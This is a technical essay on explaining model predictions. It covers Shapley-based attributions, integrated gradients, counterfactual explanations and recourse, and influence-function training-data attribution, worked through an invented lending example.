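SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", is Lundberg and Lee's name for Shapley values applied to a model's prediction. They argued that only these values satisfy three properties: the scores sum to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. They thought a fourth property, symmetry, was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample. For the product x₁·x₂·x₃, always adding the features in the same order satisfies all three properties but gives the last feature all the credit. The theorem therefore needs symmetry, but this does not affect the Shapley value itself.

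The amount of computation is a more practical problem. The formula uses v for every set of features, and n features have 2ⁿ sets: 8 for the invented lender, 16,384 for a model with 14 features and over a billion for one with 30. An analyst can instead draw some orders at random and average over those, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

LIME, a slightly older method, makes many altered copies of a case with some features removed, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular weighting of the copies makes this regression return the Shapley values, and they called the result Kernel SHAP. This weighting favours copies that keep nearly all the features or nearly none. With ten features, a copy that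 keeps one gets a weight of 0.1 and a copy that keeps five gets about 0.0014. LIME's designers chose their weighting by judgement, so its scores need not add up to the output, and a different definition of "close" gives different scores.

Tree models allow a shortcut called TreeSHAP. Shapley values are linear, so an analyst can score each tree separately and add the results. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes how to score each tree in a single pass from the top, tracking what share of all possible feature sets would flow down each branch. The work grows with the product of the number of trees, the leaves per tree, and the square of the depth. For 400 trees with eight leaves each and a depth of three, that is 400 × 8 × 9 = 28,800 units of work, however many features the table has. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) replaced the square of the depth with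 the depth itself.

TreeSHAP takes much less computing time than sampling. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that, for their kidney-disease data with 333 features, getting stable scores by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time, and scores for pairs of features more than three years. TreeSHAP also has no sampling error, so two analysts who use the same settings on the same model get the same answer.

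### What it means for a feature to be absent

So far, v(S) has been the output "when only the features in S are present", but most models can't run with missing values, so someone has to choose how to fill them in. The marginal approach takes them from other applicants chosen at random. The conditional approach takes them only from applicants who match this one on the features in S. The two approaches agree when the features are independent, but financial features rarely are.

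*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a two-feature example that can be adapted to lending. Suppose a model approves everyone with a high income, refuses everyone else, and ignores postcode. Half the applicants have high incomes and live north of the river, and the other half have low incomes and live south of it. If approval is 1 and refusal is 0, the average output is ½, so a refused applicant's output differs from the average by −½, which is the amount to divide between income and postcode.

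| | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −½ | 0 |
| Conditional | −¼ | −¼ |

In the conditional version, income can be inferred from postcode. If postcode is added first, the expected output drops from ½ to 0 before income is added, so postcode gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. The dummy axiom still holds for v, but v now depends on the applicants as well as the model.

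This also happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, and the conditional method gave the seven unused features non-zero scores. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model used a feature it was required to ignore. When every value in a record is unique, matching any of them against the raw data returns only that record, so all the features get equal scores. Analysts can avoid this by smoothing the data, but they then have to decide how much to smooth it.

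Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal averages are the correct definition. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world, and that an analyst can change one input while leaving the others alone, which is the experiment the marginal average describes.

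In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They fitted a logistic regression to loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set the top features to their averages one at a time. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. However, this result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is the change from setting that feature to its average.

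In their other, more informative experiment, they took real gene readings from leukaemia patients and invented a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores spread the credit across the group and helped identify more of the 40. But using marginal scores with a different kind of regression, which spreads its weights across correlated genes, also helped, so a researcher who wants to learn about the world may do better to change the model than the attribution method.

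The marginal approach can create applicants who could not exist, for example by combining one applicant's age of 22 with another's 30 years in the same job. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that the marginal and conditional approaches both cause serious problems, since the marginal one evaluates the model on inputs unlike its training data and the conditional one needs an extra model of how the features relate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes how a dishonest lender could exploit these artificial applicants by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but shows no bias on the combinations that LIME and Kernel SHAP send it.

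A causal version uses the values the other features would take if someone *set* the known ones. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) uses bike rentals as an example. The season affects the temperature, the temperature affects rentals, and the model uses only temperature. Suppose each degree above the yearly average of 12°C adds 10 rentals, and today is 13°C. The marginal method gives temperature +10 and season 0, whatever the season. If winter days average 4°C, the causal method gives season −40 and temperature +50, because the day is very warm for winter. If autumn days average 15°C, it gives season +15 and temperature −5. Most people would find these explanations more natural, but someone has to draw and defend a causal diagram, and season gets credit even though the model doesn't use it.

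For a refusal letter, the marginal version seems better, since the applicant is asking what the lender's model did. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also recommends marginal TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data, along with a discussion of the conditional version when features are structurally linked. An investigator who suspects that income is standing in for postcode might prefer conditional scores, though Chen and colleagues concede that simply checking correlations could also reveal this.

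### Integrated gradients

Deep networks have gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. In a linear model, the gradients are the weights, so multiplying each one by its feature's value gives that feature's contribution. This method can fail in a deep network because a gradient describes how the output changes only near the current input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the curve has flattened by x = 1, where its gradient is only 0.034. Multiplying the gradient by x therefore credits the feature with only 0.034, although it is responsible for the whole rise.

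Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up gradients along the way. Start at a baseline x′ and walk in a straight line to the actual input x. On each tiny step, the output changes by approximately the sum, over all features, of the gradient times the distance the feature moved. Credit each feature with its own term, add up the steps, and let them shrink towards zero:

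IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The method assigns all of the change in the output to features, so their scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, 20 to 300 steps are enough.

Take f = x₁·x₂², going from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Along the line, both features equal α.

- The gradient for x₁ is x₂², or α², and its integral is 1/3.
- The gradient for x₂ is 2x₁x₂, or 2α², and its integral is 2/3.

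If absent features are set to 0, then f(1, 0) = 0 and f(0, 1) = 0, so neither feature adds anything alone. Together they add 1, and the Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each.

The Shapley value uses only the corners, where each feature is fully off or fully on, and there this function equals x₁·x₂. Integrated gradients uses the points in between, where the square makes the output more sensitive to x₂. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if an analyst cuts each feature into many thin slices and treats every slice as a separate player, the Shapley values approach the integrated-gradients attributions.

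Both methods satisfy Shapley's four axioms. Shapley proved that only one rule can do so when each player is either in or out, but when features can take values in between, infinitely many methods satisfy the four, and choosing one requires further axioms. One axiom that favours the Shapley value is that if raising a feature can only raise the output, raising it must never lower its score. One that favours integrated gradients is that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the features' values. Both axioms sound reasonable. For a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers, Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the preference between the methods "somewhat subjective". When the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, because it sets the minimum, while the Shapley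 value splits the credit equally.

In practice, the choice of method often depends on the model. A tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so it has no useful gradient. For a network that reads a 100 × 100 image, computing exact Shapley values would require evaluating 2^10,000 sets of pixels.

Integrated gradients also satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that always give the same outputs get the same scores. Without this property, the scores may carry information about a network's architecture, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains. Some faster methods lack it, including Deep SHAP, which works backwards through a network one layer at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every input goes from 0 to 1 and a network computes x₁·x₂·x₃ by multiplying the first two inputs and then the third, Deep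 SHAP gives scores of ¼, ¼ and ½. Multiplying the last two first would give ½, ¼ and ¼, though the order in which an engineer does the multiplication shouldn't change the reasons applicants get.

### Compared with whom?

All these methods divide a difference, so they need a baseline to measure it from. The previous section showed that the same formula produces different refusal letters depending on whether the baseline is an ideal customer or an average applicant. Less extreme baselines can also change the letter. Suppose the lender's baseline is a typical approved applicant, with an income of 5, a debt ratio of 0.3 and no missed payments.

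| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (4, 0.3, 0.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Typical approved applicant (5, 0.3, 0) | 2.3 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | 1.0 | +1.5 | −2.0 | −1.2 |

Missed payments are the top reason under either of the first two baselines. When the lender compares the applicant with people it approved, income replaces the debt ratio as the second reason, so a letter with room for two reasons would lead the applicant to think about earning more rather than paying off debt.

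The last row uses a baseline of zeros, which is the default in many software implementations, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Here that would count income in the applicant's favour, because an income of 3 is better than none. The baseline also doesn't describe a possible person, since the debt ratio is undefined when income is zero.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that dependence on the baseline is a fault only when a researcher hides the choice or presents the result as the only correct answer, because different baselines suit different questions. Sundararajan and Najmi see this dependence as useful flexibility. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets a score of 0, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. That may help the applicant plan, but it would also let a lender leave age out of the letter even if age had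 counted heavily. For accountability, it seems better to fix one baseline in advance for all applicants and publish it, because a lender that could choose case by case could pick whichever reasons were easiest to defend.

### Pixels and word fragments

Since single pixels mean almost nothing, analysts display their scores as a heatmap and look for shapes. Some methods group the pixels first. LIME divides a picture into patches and greys out whole patches at a time, while XRAI averages the integrated-gradients scores in each region. The scores then depend on how the pixels are grouped.

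Baselines are also harder to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image for object recognition, but the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so any pixel that is black in the photograph scores 0. A network could recognise a crow entirely by its black feathers, and the feathers would get no credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends a blurred or average image instead.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and convert each token into a list of numbers. A common baseline sets all those numbers to zero. Phrases such as "not bad" cause a larger problem, even when the network rates them correctly. Suppose a network that rates film reviews gives "not" alone −0.5, "bad" alone −2 and "not bad" +1. The Shapley value gives "not" a score of +1.25 and "bad" −0.25. The total is correct, but a reader might conclude that the network treats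 "not" as praise. Lundberg and colleagues extended SHAP to score pairs separately, which would show a joint effect of +3.5 here.

When a model writes text instead of rating it, the analyst must first decide which number to divide, such as the probability of the next token or of the whole answer. The same prompt may also produce different answers on different runs, and repeated passes through a very large model take a lot of computation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls attribution for large language models largely an open problem.

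### What a study should report

The same work proposes a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. Three items specify which model and output the scores explain, what counts as a feature, and what the baseline is. Four cover the method, including how it fills in absent features, which axioms it satisfies, and how much error its approximations add. The last three cover evidence: a check that the scores depend on what the model has learned, measures of faithfulness and stability, and a list of known failures that might apply.

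Its worked example is a boosted-tree credit model with 14 features. The one-paragraph report on it lists the output as the probability of default, the baseline as 1,000 records from the training data, and the method as marginal TreeSHAP, computed exactly. It also includes the correlation between income and the debt-to-income ratio, which is 0.71, and a warning that the method gives too little credit to their joint effect.

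Two researchers proposed the checklist, and they say it is not a community standard. It would still be a clear improvement on a bar chart alone, because a validator could reproduce the scores and see which choices produced them. But the checklist only requires a study to state its baseline, not to defend it. A lender could complete all ten items honestly after trying several baselines and keeping the one that removed an awkward reason from the letter.

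## The view that an explanation says what would have changed the result

An attribution table gives a refused loan applicant reasons for the decision but doesn't show how to get the loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2017) argue that a lender can show this without describing its model, by giving a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have changed the decision. In their example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000.

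Their argument starts from what people want to do with an explanation: understand the decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. They think none of this requires knowing the model's internal logic, which is hard to convey to a layperson when a network has millions of parameters. A counterfactual describes only how the output depends on facts about the applicant, so the lender can keep its formula secret.

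Counterfactuals also avoid Rudin's objection to imitations of a model, because anyone who can submit cases to the model itself can enter £45,000 and check the answer.

### Finding the smallest change

Many changes would reverse a refusal, and an income of £10 million would probably be one of them. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the smallest. They search for the altered case x′ that minimises

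λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, f is the model, y′ is the wanted output and d is a distance between the two cases. The first term penalizes missing the wanted output. The search repeats with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to y′.

For a deep network, this search uses the same gradient methods as training but adjusts the input instead of the weights. It can get stuck in a local minimum, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternatives.

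For a linear model, the smallest change that would reverse a decision can be calculated exactly. Measured by straight-line distance, the nearest approved version of the refused applicant earns €21 more a month, has a debt ratio of about 0.331 and has missed 1.975 payments instead of 2. The calculation is correct, but the applicant can't use it as advice because missed payments come in whole numbers. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) uses integer programming to search over a grid of permitted changes, such as whole numbers of payments. It either finds the easiest combination that reverses the decision or proves that none exists.

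Trees have no useful gradient, so software has to find what would change the result by trying different inputs. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes how one setting of the program DiCE does this. It replaces one feature with a value from another case in the training data, then tries two features, and so on, until the result changes.

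### What would have got the applicant the loan

The applicant's score of −0.7 has to rise by 0.7 for the lender to approve.

| Change to one feature | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 3 to 4.4 | 0 | approval |
| Debt ratio from 0.5 to 0.325 | 0 | approval |
| Missed payments from 2 to 1 | −0.1 | refusal |
| Missed payments from 2 to 0 | 0.5 | approval |

When contributions were measured from the average applicant, missed payments ranked first and income last. An applicant who saw only this ranking might prove that one of the missed payments was a bank error, but the lender would still refuse. A higher income alone would be enough to change the decision. Income even scored zero in the Shapley division of the decision, because that calculation raised it only to the average of 4, not to 4.4.

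Both accounts are true of the formula. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) says that a list of main reasons works more like a justification, while a counterfactual works more like practical guidance. An applicant who gets only the guidance may never learn what counted most heavily against them.

Lenders often send the list and hope it also works as guidance. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested this in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, using loan data from FICO. They fitted a logistic regression, took the four features that SHAP or LIME scored highest for each refused person, and checked whether any feasible change to one of them alone would bring approval. No such change existed for 77.3% of the SHAP explanations and 92.7% of the LIME explanations.

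Those figures are less bad than they look, because only 41.0% of the refused people could have reversed the decision by changing a single feature. Another 36.8% needed to change two or more, and 22.2% could not have reversed it. Even a perfect list would have failed for 59% of them. Still, SHAP named a single feature that would have reversed the decision for only 22.7% of people, although 41.0% had one.

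Cheon and colleagues also found cases where a list could mislead people about how to change a feature. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. A boosted-tree model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only income change that would have led to approval was a drop of at least 581. A counterfactual would at least give the exact value, though someone who overshot it could be refused again.

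### Someone has to choose

The refused applicant could also get the loan with an income of 3.6 and a debt ratio of 0.4, or with many other combinations. Wachter and colleagues accept this and recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, though the lender still decides which to show.

Hinns and colleagues give an example in which a lender, Bob, tells Alice that she would have got a loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. It is also true that she would have got the loan if she were a man. Bob has said that he prefers explanations that change the fewest features, and this second explanation changes only one, but he does not tell Alice about it.

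An auditor would struggle to catch him. Hinns and colleagues generated explanations for a census dataset with and without permission to change sensitive features, using many random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). An auditor couldn't rely on longer explanations as a sign that sensitive features had been left out. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted search changed fewer features on average, because DiCE stops at the first success and often misses shorter answers. In another test, an auditor with the full code checked ten cases and found nothing wrong, though checking 100 would have exposed eight suspicious ones. Hinns and colleagues conclude that lenders should have to fix and standardise the procedure, because detection afterwards is so unreliable.

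The choice of distance also affects the answer. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, and adding up the results. They tried several distances on a small network that predicted law students' grades. Without any scaling, and with race restricted to its two recorded values, the search proposed a previous grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. Scaling fixed this, and adding absolute changes instead of squared ones kept most features unchanged.

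Even with sensible scaling, which change is smallest for a person depends on the other customers. Suppose the typical variation among the invented lender's customers is 1 for income and 0.1 for the debt ratio. Raising income to 4.4 is then a distance of 1.4 and cutting the debt ratio to 0.325 is a distance of 1.75, so the lender recommends a higher income. If the debt ratio's typical variation were 0.15, its distance would drop to about 1.17 and the lender would recommend paying off debt, even though the applicant and the formula are the same.

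Barocas and colleagues say that applicants care about how much money, time and effort a change would take, which varies from person to person. To estimate this, a lender would need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans, so respecting the applicant's choices would mean intruding on their privacy. An interactive tool would avoid this by letting applicants try out changes themselves. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) favours repeated queries of this kind because no single counterfactual is sure to give someone what they need to contest a decision. Barocas and colleagues point out that enough queries would reveal the model. A lender that wants to keep its model secret therefore has a reason to limit queries, but that seems a weak reason to refuse an applicant a few.

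### Features are not actions

Researchers in algorithmic recourse study what a person could actually do to reverse a decision, such as a lender's refusal of a loan. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) separates this from the question of why the lender refused. Many objections to counterfactuals come from using one statement to answer both questions.

Some changes are impossible, such as going back to make the two missed payments on time. When *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) tested its method on German credit data without restrictions, one suggestion was that an applicant change their age. With age fixed and the number of changes limited, the method suggested a smaller loan over a shorter period.

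Restrictions can also show that someone has no realistic way to get approval. Even with no debt, an applicant to the invented lender who has eight missed payments would need an income of 7.6. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) proves that, for models that take past cases as part of their input, as TabPFN does, some people may have no recourse if every feature has limits and at least one can't change. Whether someone has recourse depends on where an analyst sets the limits, since almost anyone could get a loan if the analyst allowed incomes to rise tenfold.

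Current methods often fix protected traits such as sex or race too. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) does this so that its recommendations concern only financial behaviour. This is appropriate for advice, but it makes discrimination harder to detect, because a search that can't change Alice's sex can't show that it mattered. In the law-school experiment, the unrestricted search changed Black students' race to white, which exposed the network's dependence on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't mention race is not evidence that race was irrelevant. A lender should probably run both searches and give the unrestricted results to whoever checks for discrimination.

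Changing one feature can also change another. The income of 4.4 in the table above is correct only if the debt ratio stays fixed, but a pay rise lowers the ratio if the debt stays the same. With the lower ratio, an income of about 3.67 is enough, so the raise needed is about €670 a month rather than the €1,400 given by the simple counterfactual.

The recommended change can also be too small. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1. An applicant who has an income of 1 and spends 0.5 needs a rise of 0.5 if spending stays the same. If people spend a share α of any extra income, the rise has to be 0.5/(1 − α). Someone who spends half of the extra income therefore needs a rise of 1, and someone who spends all of it can never qualify by earning more.

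Causal recourse handles this with a model of how the features affect one another. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) sets out the usual steps. The analyst infers the person's unobserved circumstances from the data, sets the chosen feature to its new value, works out how the other features would change, and runs the lender's model again.

Wachter and colleagues reply that accurate causal models are very hard to build, and that counterfactuals have uses that don't need them, such as finding errors. If a credit bureau has recorded two missed payments that never happened, correcting the record doesn't change the person's income or debt, so it is correct to hold them fixed. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to find errors, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to change jobs.

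*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) assumes that the analyst already knows the causal model. Plečko and colleagues assume less, and they also drop the common assumption that nothing else about the person changes between attempts. A student who fails an exam and attends office hours before the retake may also have slept better or worse. Their method therefore estimates the probability of success. The estimate is more reliable with records of the same people before and after they acted, which a lender could collect from applicants who reapply.

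### Advice that expires

Paying off debt may take a year, and by then the lender may have retrained its model. Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model has changed.

Another response is to recommend a change large enough to survive retraining. Often, many models fit the same data about equally well but treat some people differently, which is known as predictive multiplicity. Turbal and colleagues look for a change that all of these models would accept. For a linear model with weights θ, they require

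θ·x′ − √(2ε x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ t

The first term is the current model's score for the altered case, and t is the cut-off. The square root is a safety margin. It grows with ε, the loss of fit that still counts as "about equally good", and shrinks when the data determine the weights more precisely, as measured by the matrix H. If the margin for the refused applicant were 0.3, the income needed would rise from 4.4 to 5. For a neural network, the method applies this formula only to the last layer.

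On FICO data, every change recommended by Turbal and colleagues' method still worked after they retrained their neural networks with new random seeds, compared with 83% for T:Rex, an earlier robust method. When they deliberately perturbed the network's weights instead, T:Rex fell to 0% and their method stayed at 100%, but their method's recommended changes were about 80% larger. On German credit data, the two methods performed almost equally well. For the extra safety, applicants need a larger raise or have to repay more debt, and they might prefer to choose that trade-off themselves.

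These tests treat retraining as independent of the advice. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, show that advice can also stop working because people follow it. A company screening software engineers might tell rejected applicants to get a master's degree or to be more active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The degree teaches them something, but they can fake GitHub activity with automated tools. If enough of them do, that activity will stop predicting skill and the next model will no longer use it.

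In a simulation by König and colleagues based on college admissions, ordinary counterfactuals and standard causal recourse both recommended changing a sign of ability rather than ability itself. After the model was retrained on data that included people who had followed this advice, acceptance among them fell by nearly 80%. Advice that improved applicants' actual qualifications remained fully effective. The simulation made signs of ability easier to change than its causes, so a drop this large is possible but not necessarily typical. König and colleagues recommend advising only changes that improve the real outcome. This would also make Wachter and colleagues' promise easier to keep, since the lender would be approving people who had become more likely to repay.

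### Tiny changes to images

With deep networks for images, the smallest change that alters the result is often one that nobody can see. Suppose a network reads 10,000 pixels and, near the current picture, each pixel has a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. That could easily change the label from "sparrow" to "lorry", while the picture looks the same. Researchers call such images adversarial examples and usually study them as attacks.

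Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, show that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for producing the two give the same results. A change to an image that is invisible to people but alters the network's output therefore meets the definition of a counterfactual and is perfectly faithful to the network. It may interest a validator because it shows that the network is fragile. But it is a poor explanation, since "the network would have classified the bird as a lorry if 10,000 pixels had been slightly different" doesn't refer to anything a person could recognise, check or act on. According to Browne and Swift, counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples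 differ in the meaning of what changes.

Wachter and colleagues saw this problem in 2017 and said that an altered case must be possible as well as close to the original. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes enforcing this by penalising images that don't resemble real ones, or by using networks trained to resist adversarial changes. Many newer methods use diffusion models, which generate realistic images. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) restricts the edits to the regions that matter most for the decision, and runs more than 30 times faster than the method it builds on.

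The results are much easier to understand, but they depend on both the classifier and the diffusion model. If the edited bird has a longer beak, the classifier may have responded to the beak, or the diffusion model may have lengthened it because birds with the new colouring usually have long beaks. An analyst can tell these explanations apart by changing only the beak and running the classifier again.

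## The view that the training data explain the output

A counterfactual shows the refused applicant what to change but takes the lender's rule as given. That rule was learned from data on past borrowers, so advocates of training-data attribution think an explanation of an output should identify the training examples behind it and score each one.

People who hold this view see several uses for tracing outputs to training data. A lender that traced loan refusals to one branch's wrongly recorded defaults could correct the records and refit the model. With language models, credit and money are also at stake. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, point out that the people whose writing trains these models have little control over its use and get little of the income, while users can't tell when an output plagiarises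 someone. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, add that tracing outputs to data would make AI systems easier to audit. It could also help people assign blame, for instance if a chatbot gave dangerous advice that it had learned from a dataset somebody sold.

Most of these uses depend on a causal claim, that the output would have been different without the example.

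### Deleting one borrower

For a linear regression, statisticians can check this claim exactly without refitting the model. Suppose a lender fits a straight line to four past borrowers to predict how much people will repay from their income alone. Money is in thousands of euros, and the line has a slope of 0.16.

| Income | Amount repaid | Residual | Leverage | Slope without this borrower | Cook's distance |
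|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −0.77 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 11 | 4 | −0.21 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 32 |

The residual is the amount repaid minus the line's prediction. Leverage measures how unusual a borrower's inputs are. With one input x and n borrowers, it is

leverage = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average income, here 5. Deleting a borrower changes the slope by exactly

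−(x − x̄) × residual / [Σ(x − x̄)² × (1 − leverage)]

For the borrower with an income of 11, this is −6 × (−0.21) / (50 × 0.03) = 0.84, which takes the slope from 0.16 to 1. Cook's distance, which the statistician R. Dennis Cook introduced in 1977, measures how far all the predictions move together:

Cook's distance = residual² × leverage / [p × s² × (1 − leverage)²]

Here p is the number of parameters (2) and s² is the estimated variance of the errors (0.735).

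The line is flat almost entirely because of the borrower with an income of 11. The line passes close to this borrower, leaving a small residual, so someone checking only for large errors would overlook the most influential record.

The invented lender's logistic regression has no exact formula of this kind, but it takes seconds to refit, so the lender could delete any past loan and see how the result changes. The lender can also easily test TabPFN, the pretrained network that takes a table of past loans as input with each new application, by leaving out a row and running the network again. This test doesn't show how the artificial tables used in pretraining affect the output. An ordinary deep network has to be retrained for every deletion, which is impractical for millions of examples.

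### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions use the finished model to estimate the effect of deleting training data. They come from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives the full three-step derivation.

Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss, where the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts example z. Give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

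(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

With ε = 0 this is the original problem, and with ε = −1/n the example is gone.

At a minimum, the gradient is zero. If ε changes slightly, the minimum moves, but the gradient there must still be zero. Differentiating this condition at ε = 0 gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and its inverse makes the parameters move further in flatter directions.

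The last step is to work out what this movement does to the query z′, the output that someone wants explained. By the chain rule, that means multiplying by the gradient of the query's loss. Setting ε to −1/n and dropping the constant 1/n leaves

influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

A positive score means that deleting z would make the model worse at predicting the query, so z supported that output.

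The mean of 2, 4 and 12 is a simple test. The model is a single number m, and the loss for each value x is ½(x − m)². The best m is 6, where the gradient for the value 12 is 6 − 12 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so m moves at a rate of 6 as 12 gains weight. Deleting 12 means setting its added weight ε to −1/3, so the estimated change in the mean is −2. But the mean of 2 and 4 is 3, so the true change is −3. The estimate assumes that m keeps moving at the same rate, but the rate grows as 12 loses weight because 2 and 4 count for relatively more.

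In any least-squares model, an influence function's estimate of the change in the parameters is the true change multiplied by (1 − leverage). Each of the three numbers has a leverage of 1/3, so the estimate is two-thirds of the true change. With 1,000 numbers, it would be only 0.1% too small. But for the borrower with an income of 11, the multiplier is 0.03, and the influence function would predict that the slope rises to about 0.185, when it actually rises to 1. The estimate is therefore least accurate for very unusual examples, which may be the ones most worth finding.

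Deleting several examples at once makes the error larger. When 4 and 12 are deleted from the numbers 2, 4 and 12, the separate estimates add up to a fall of about 1.3 in the mean. The mean actually falls by 4, from 6 to 2, since only the 2 remains.

### What goes wrong in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the model is at a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Deep networks usually don't meet this condition. If a network multiplies two of its weights together, for example, weights of 2 and 3 give the same output as weights of 1 and 6, so moving between these settings doesn't change the loss. The curvature in that direction is zero, and inverting H would mean dividing by zero. In other directions the loss may curve downwards. Engineers also tend to stop training before the network reaches a minimum. The usual fix is to adjust H until it has an inverse, but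 Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the scores then estimate something other than the effect of a deletion.

That effect is hard to measure. Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks, and this difference can easily be larger than the effect of one sentence. Repetition is another problem, because if 50 documents state a fact, deleting any one may change nothing, even though the model learned the fact from them together.

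Size matters too. A network with 100 million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, so researchers have to approximate it or avoid it.

Gradient similarity ignores curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. A training example then scores highly if learning from it would move the weights in the same direction as learning from the query. TracIn, an earlier method of this type, adds up these similarities over several checkpoints saved during training.

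K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer separately from two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million. EK-FAC adds a correction that requires another pass through the data. TrackStar compresses every gradient with a random projection and estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together. It also gives less weight to directions that dominate the queries.

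Other methods, such as SOURCE and MAGIC, do not require the model to be at a minimum of the loss. They "unroll" training, which means they follow an example's effect through the later updates. Sindlinger and colleagues expect these methods to match the effect of actually deleting examples more closely, but did not test them because they require too much computation when there are many queries.

The basic gradient computations now run on very large models. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handled models with up to 110 billion parameters on four graphics processors. But each timing run scored only 512 training sequences, and a large language model's training data may contain billions.

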